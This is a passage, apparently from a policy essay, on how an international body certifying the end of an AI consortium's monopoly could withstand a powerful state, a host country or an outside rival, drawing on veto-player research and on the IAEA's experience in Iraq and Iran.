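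If the mandate had to be renewed, opponents could concentrate their pressure before each expiry date. In the last year, members would know that an unpopular verdict could end the institution, and a state with a veto could demand almost anything for its consent. A lapse would be worse. If exclusivity outlived the body, nobody could certify that it was safe to end, and if it ended with the body, a state could free its companies from the ban by blocking renewal. The mandate should therefore continue unless governments agree on a replacement. Every ten years, each parliament could publish the body's record of forecasts and the auditors' reports, then vote on whether to keep the mandate, amend it or begin negotiations on a successor. A majority for change in most member states would oblige governments to negotiate, and the body's existing members would keep working under the old mandate until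 the new one took effect.

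## When a powerful state rejects the body's verdict

Lisa Cook kept her seat on the Federal Reserve's board in 2025 because American judges ruled that she could stay and the president accepted the ruling. A treaty court could also rule against the United States or China, but neither country's police would take its orders. Most of the protections described so far make it unlawful or difficult to change the certifying body's verdict, but they don't stop a powerful state from ignoring it.

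### Who can block a reversal

Domestic courts have no armies either, and a president obeys them partly because legislators, officials and voters would oppose him if he didn't. In political science, a "veto player" is anyone whose agreement a government needs to change a policy. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, argue that independent central banks make a government's promises more believable where there are several veto players. A ruler who needs nobody's consent can dismiss the bank's governor whenever a decision displeases him, so the public has little reason to trust the law that makes the bank independent. If a coalition partner or a second chamber must also agree to the dismissal, the ruler may be unable to remove the governor. Keefer and Stasavage find that politically motivated replacements of governors are rarer in countries with several veto players, especially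 when those players want different things.

Differences between the parties can protect a decision from being overruled. Suppose a central bank has set inflation at 2 per cent, and two parties must agree to overrule it. If one wants 6 per cent and the other wants 5, both prefer 5 to 2, so they overrule the bank. If the second party instead wants 3 per cent, it will accept any rate up to 4, so the two can still raise inflation, but not above 4. If the second party wants 2 per cent, the bank's decision stands.

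Keefer and Stasavage (2002) argue in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* that veto players matter much less for a fixed exchange rate, another way for a government to commit itself to a policy. A plausible reason is that a finance minister can often devalue overnight without asking anyone. Leaving a treaty can be just as easy. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress.

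The other member states could veto changes to the certifying body's treaty, which would stop a great power from rewriting the mandate but not from leaving. National legislatures could make leaving harder. In 2023, the US Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Every member of the consortium could pass a similar law when it ratifies the treaty, though this would achieve little in a one-party state.

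The closest international counterpart to a veto may be physical control over computing infrastructure. Finke describes proposals under which the members of an AI agreement would hold keys to one another's infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a project by withholding its key. A hostile member could use the same power to shut down legitimate work. Finke doesn't assume that such a system will exist, and he expects that without it great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

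### Agents or trustees

Scholars of international courts disagree about how far a state's power over a court's existence lets it control the court's decisions. Paul Stephan, a law professor, argues that international judges avoid upsetting governments that can replace them, and that a government can correct a wayward court by nominating "sounder" candidates. On this view, the judges are the states' agents. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, answers that they are usually trustees, whom states choose for their professional reputation and who use their own judgement to make decisions on someone else's behalf.

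In *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*, Alter accepts that states hold the ultimate power over courts, which they create through a contract they can revoke. But she thinks threats to revoke it work badly. An angry government has to persuade other governments to join in, and judges who care about their professional standing may prefer being punished to giving in publicly. A government that bullies a respected court also risks losing the sympathy of the people the court serves.

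One of her examples is a 2001 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body against American restrictions on lamb from Australia and New Zealand. The ruling relied on an interpretation of trade law that the United States had opposed, and American politicians accused the judges of inventing obligations. The United States still lifted the restrictions nine months early, at a cost of $42.7 million.

In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting rebels. The United States boycotted the main hearing, and the judges ruled against it anyway. It ignored the judgment and permanently withdrew from the court's general compulsory jurisdiction. Alter argues that the case still affected American policy, because Congress first voted against aid to the rebels 15 days after an early ruling. Her source is Nicaragua's own lawyer, and Congress was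 already divided, so the court may deserve only part of the credit.

Alter also objects that the agent theory is impossible to disprove, because judges who rarely anger powerful states may fear them or may agree with them about the law. But her critics have some evidence. Eric Posner argues that the United States punished the court by withdrawing and that great powers have used it less over time. Alter replies that its caseload kept growing. She also acknowledges modest evidence from Erik Voeten that judges with shorter terms are more restrained. In 2014 Manfred Elsig and Mark Pollack argued that governments used appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body to influence its rulings.

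Alter wrote that states found international courts so useful that destroying one was "off the table". After she published this, the United States closed the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it, without help from any ally. This is the strongest evidence against her account. She seems to have been right that sitting judges can withstand threats, but she underestimated what one government could do with a veto over their successors. Squatrito's *Balancing as a Trustee and Agent* presents the WTO's dispute system as having to be both trustee and agent, which fits this history better than treating it as only one of them.

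Alter (2008) distinguishes delegation that binds others from delegation that binds the delegating government. States accept the first kind more readily because they give up less sovereignty. A certifying body would do both. Refusing a certificate mostly binds countries and companies outside the consortium, while issuing one takes a privilege away from the consortium's members. The members might therefore respect ten refusals in a row and then reject the first certificate. Outsiders could infer very little from the members' respect for refusals about how they would react when a certificate was issued.

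### The nuclear inspectors in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, is a harder test case than a trade tribunal because its findings can affect whether countries go to war. Its inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that aluminium tubes American officials had linked to uranium enrichment were probably for rockets, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

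Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

ElBaradei resisted intense pressure and reached the right conclusion, but he didn't stop the war. His report may have given hesitant members of the Security Council a reason to refuse the resolution that Britain and the United States wanted. France, Germany and Russia were already opposed, so it is hard to know how much difference it made.

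The American government then tried to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term as head of the IAEA. It argued that the heads of international organisations should serve only two terms and looked for a rival candidate. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had intercepted his calls with Iranian diplomats and were searching them for material to use against him. He needed two-thirds of the board's vote, so if all 35 members had voted, 12 votes against him would have been enough to block him. The United States never gathered enough support and dropped its objection in June 2005. The board reappointed him by consensus, and that October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

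The same administration had removed José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation three years earlier. ElBaradei was harder to remove because he was better known, events in Iraq had proved him right, and European governments needed his agency for their own negotiations with Iran. This supports Alter's view that reputation protects a trustee. But the United States had a chance to force him out only because he needed reappointment, which a single nine-year term would have avoided.

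### Iran's break with the inspectors

The United States ignored inspectors' findings in Iraq, but Iran has stopped inspectors from gathering information. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. The declaration probably didn't cause Israel's attack, which had been in preparation for much longer than a day, but Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

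Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites for a time, as TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* describes, but they never regained normal access. A second war began in February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Russia and China can each veto any penalty there. Veto players can therefore protect a state that defies an international body, just as they can protect a central bank from its government.

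In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent a bomb needs. For about 18 months, the agency has been unable to track the stockpile continuously, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

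JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran has told the agency inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, told the Security Council in October that no state can suspend its obligations on its own. His legal case is strong, but inspections haven't resumed. Iran is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though its parliament has put withdrawal on the agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* Withdrawal would require three months' notice.

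The agency has remained independent through all this, in that it has neither cleared Iran nor claimed that Iran is building a bomb. A finding is independent if its makers would have reached it even if every government had wanted the opposite. How much the finding changes events is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what the losing state stands to gain or lose. Alter suggests judging a court's effect by asking what would have happened without it, since counting how often states comply can mislead. A state may obey a ruling that requires what it already planned to do, or ignore a ruling that later changes votes in its parliament.

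### When a state complies

A simple condition captures this. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain by defying a verdict, *B* the benefits of membership it would lose, and *P* the penalties it expects. The state complies while

*G* < *B* + *P*.

In the lamb case, the United States would have gained nine more months of protection for its sheep farmers by defying the ruling, but it would have risked retaliation from its trading partners. In 2003 the American government thought it had much to gain from invading Iraq, and no other country could impose a serious penalty. A penalty deters a state only if the state believes that complying will spare it, and Iran had already suffered bombing and renewed sanctions by the time the board referred it to the Security Council.

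Long terms and removal protection don't reduce *G*, because they don't make advanced AI less valuable. They don't add much to *B* either, except for members that value having an honest judge. They may raise *P*, since other governments will be more willing to punish a state for defying a verdict they consider fair. Suppose the state would lose 40 under a joint penalty, and better insulation raises the chance of that penalty from a quarter to a half. *P* then rises from 10 to 20. If *B* is 10, the state now complies if it would gain less than 30 from defiance, rather than less than 20.

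Insulation most affects the cost of secretly steering the body, which the condition omits. The next table uses the same invented figures, under the assumption that better insulation raises this cost from 5 to 40. The state chooses whichever option costs it least.

| Insulation | Gain the state gives up by complying | Cost of steering the body | Cost of open defiance (*B* + *P*) | What the state does |
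|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 5 | 20 | Steers the body |
| Strong | 15 | 40 | 30 | Complies |
| Weak | 50 | 5 | 20 | Steers the body |
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 30 | Defies it openly |

Better insulation makes a state with a moderate interest comply, but it pushes a state with a very strong interest into open defiance. Open defiance is still better in one respect, because other governments can see it and respond, whereas a corrupt certificate misleads them. If open defiance would start an arms race or a war, though, some governments might prefer a body that gives way quietly.

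The condition may also stop holding after states sign the treaty. Finke notes that a good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, and that nobody knows whether they will. A government that expected its own AI systems to replace most of its imports would lose little by angering its trading partners. The treaty should therefore give members something new every year, such as access to the consortium's latest discoveries, because a benefit that a state received in full when it signed gives it no reason to stay.

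### A draft charter under pressure

Suppose the certifying body's charter provides for nine members, staggered nine-year terms, removal only for cause, an endowment and a seven-vote rule. How well these protections work depends heavily on which of three kinds of pressure the body faces.

| Device | A leading member threatens to leave | The host state blocks certification | An outside rival catches up |
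|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-year terms | Helps | Helps a little | No effect |
| For-cause removal | Helps | Helps a little | No effect |
| Endowment | Helps | Helps if the money is abroad | No effect |
| Seven votes | Helps | Makes it worse | May delay a response |

### A leading state threatens to withdraw

The most advanced member state could announce in January that it will leave unless the body certifies by summer. It can't dismiss anyone or stop their salaries, and only one seat falls vacant that year, so it is unlikely to win seven votes. The body can therefore refuse honestly, but the charter can't stop the state from leaving.

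The terms of withdrawal then matter a great deal. Finke recommends letting a state leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members bound while the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements Finke cites.

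A four-month withdrawal period is too short for a leading state that simply wants to be free of the treaty. A certificate would take 180 days to end exclusivity, so the state could free itself sooner by withdrawing, even if the body were about to grant the certificate. The treaty could allow four months when the body confirms that an outsider is catching up and require twelve in all other cases. But Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Omitting the withdrawal clause wouldn't prevent states from leaving, because general treaty law allows a state to leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider's success might count as one.

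The treaty should also say that a refusal to certify never counts as an extraordinary event, and that a state which suspends its withdrawal notice must restart the full notice period. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the notice in 2003, it claimed it had only one day left.

A threat to leave the treaty could distort even an honest verdict, as a reckless secret project could. If the leading state is going to break the monopoly anyway, officially ending it adds less risk, so the threat becomes an argument for certification. The body should publish one risk estimate for if the state stays and another for if it leaves, and base certification only on the first. Governments that want to make a concession can then do so openly, by amending the treaty.

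A state that orders more chips and electricity than its licensed work needs is probably preparing to leave, and these orders would be the best early sign. A withdrawal bill in its parliament is a weaker sign, because politicians also introduce such bills for show.

### The host state blocks certification

The state that hosts the consortium may want exclusivity to last. Three of the nine votes would be enough to prolong it, but the state may not need any votes, because its police guard the gates, its officials issue the visas and its power stations supply the computers. If it keeps the body's examiners out, they can't gather the evidence for a certificate.

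This is worse than Iran's case in one way, because the host of a monopoly would benefit from missing evidence. The IAEA can't clear Iran while inspectors can't enter its nuclear sites, so the missing evidence counts against the country withholding it. Even independent members with a large endowment could learn nothing for years, and the seven-vote rule would make things worse, since members with little evidence are less likely to agree.

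Making the consortium forfeit its profits while it withholds evidence would help, provided customers pay into an account the host can't control. The consortium could also send its training records every day to an archive in another member state, so the host could block only new evidence. The archive should probably exclude model weights, because a second copy would give thieves another target. The body should have its headquarters in a different country from the consortium.

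Finke argues that if restrictions end only after a particular state joins a global AI project, that state would have considerable influence over how long they last. A host that nobody can replace would have similar influence. The treaty could name a second host in advance and let governments move the consortium there after, say, 90 days of obstruction. Building new facilities would take months or years, so the threat to move would be more credible if part of the consortium already worked in the second country.

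A host would probably start with small obstacles. Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022 and barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country in September 2023. It suspended cooperation nearly two years after that. The certifying body could publish how long the consortium takes to answer its requests and how many of its staff the host has turned away. If the usual wait rose from five days to 25 with no change in the requests, other governments should act while the examiners still have some access.

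### A rival outside the agreement catches up

The length of the members' terms makes no difference to a state that never signed the treaty. If that state can train models as advanced as the consortium's, the charter can't stop it. The body can still help governments by telling them whether the state has really caught up.

Members that wanted exclusivity to end would have a motive to exaggerate the rival's progress. The aluminium tubes and the Niger documents show how governments can treat weak evidence about another country's programme as strong. An insulated body could check documents for forgery and ask independent engineers whether the claims make sense. But it would have no right to inspect a country outside the treaty, so it would depend on intelligence from the same members and would sometimes have to say that it didn't know.

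The four-month notice period was meant for this case, but it works only if members detect the rival early. Suppose they discover the construction site two months after work begins and give notice immediately. They would be free to compete in month six, but a rival building at the fastest pace so far would have finished in month four. If the rival needed 12 months, the fastest schedule anyone has planned for a gigawatt-scale data centre, members would be free six months before it finished. A member without a large data centre of its own might need another four months to build one.

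Ending exclusivity may be the wrong response. The consortium already has computers and researchers, and allowing dozens of companies to join the race wouldn't slow the rival. Governments could instead offer the rival a share of the consortium's discoveries in return for signing the treaty, or restrict its supply of chips. If governments ask the body for an emergency verdict, it should estimate the risk of keeping exclusivity as well as the risk of ending it. Seven members may find it hard to agree within 30 days on so little evidence, but the treaty shouldn't require fewer votes in an emergency, because a state could then try to create an emergency to get an easier vote.

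The body could give governments more time by publishing an annual estimate of how many months the consortium is ahead of its closest outside rival. If the lead fell from 24 months to 16 in one year, the rival would catch up in another two years at the same pace. Governments should open negotiations then, while the consortium still has discoveries that the rival can't match and could get only by joining.
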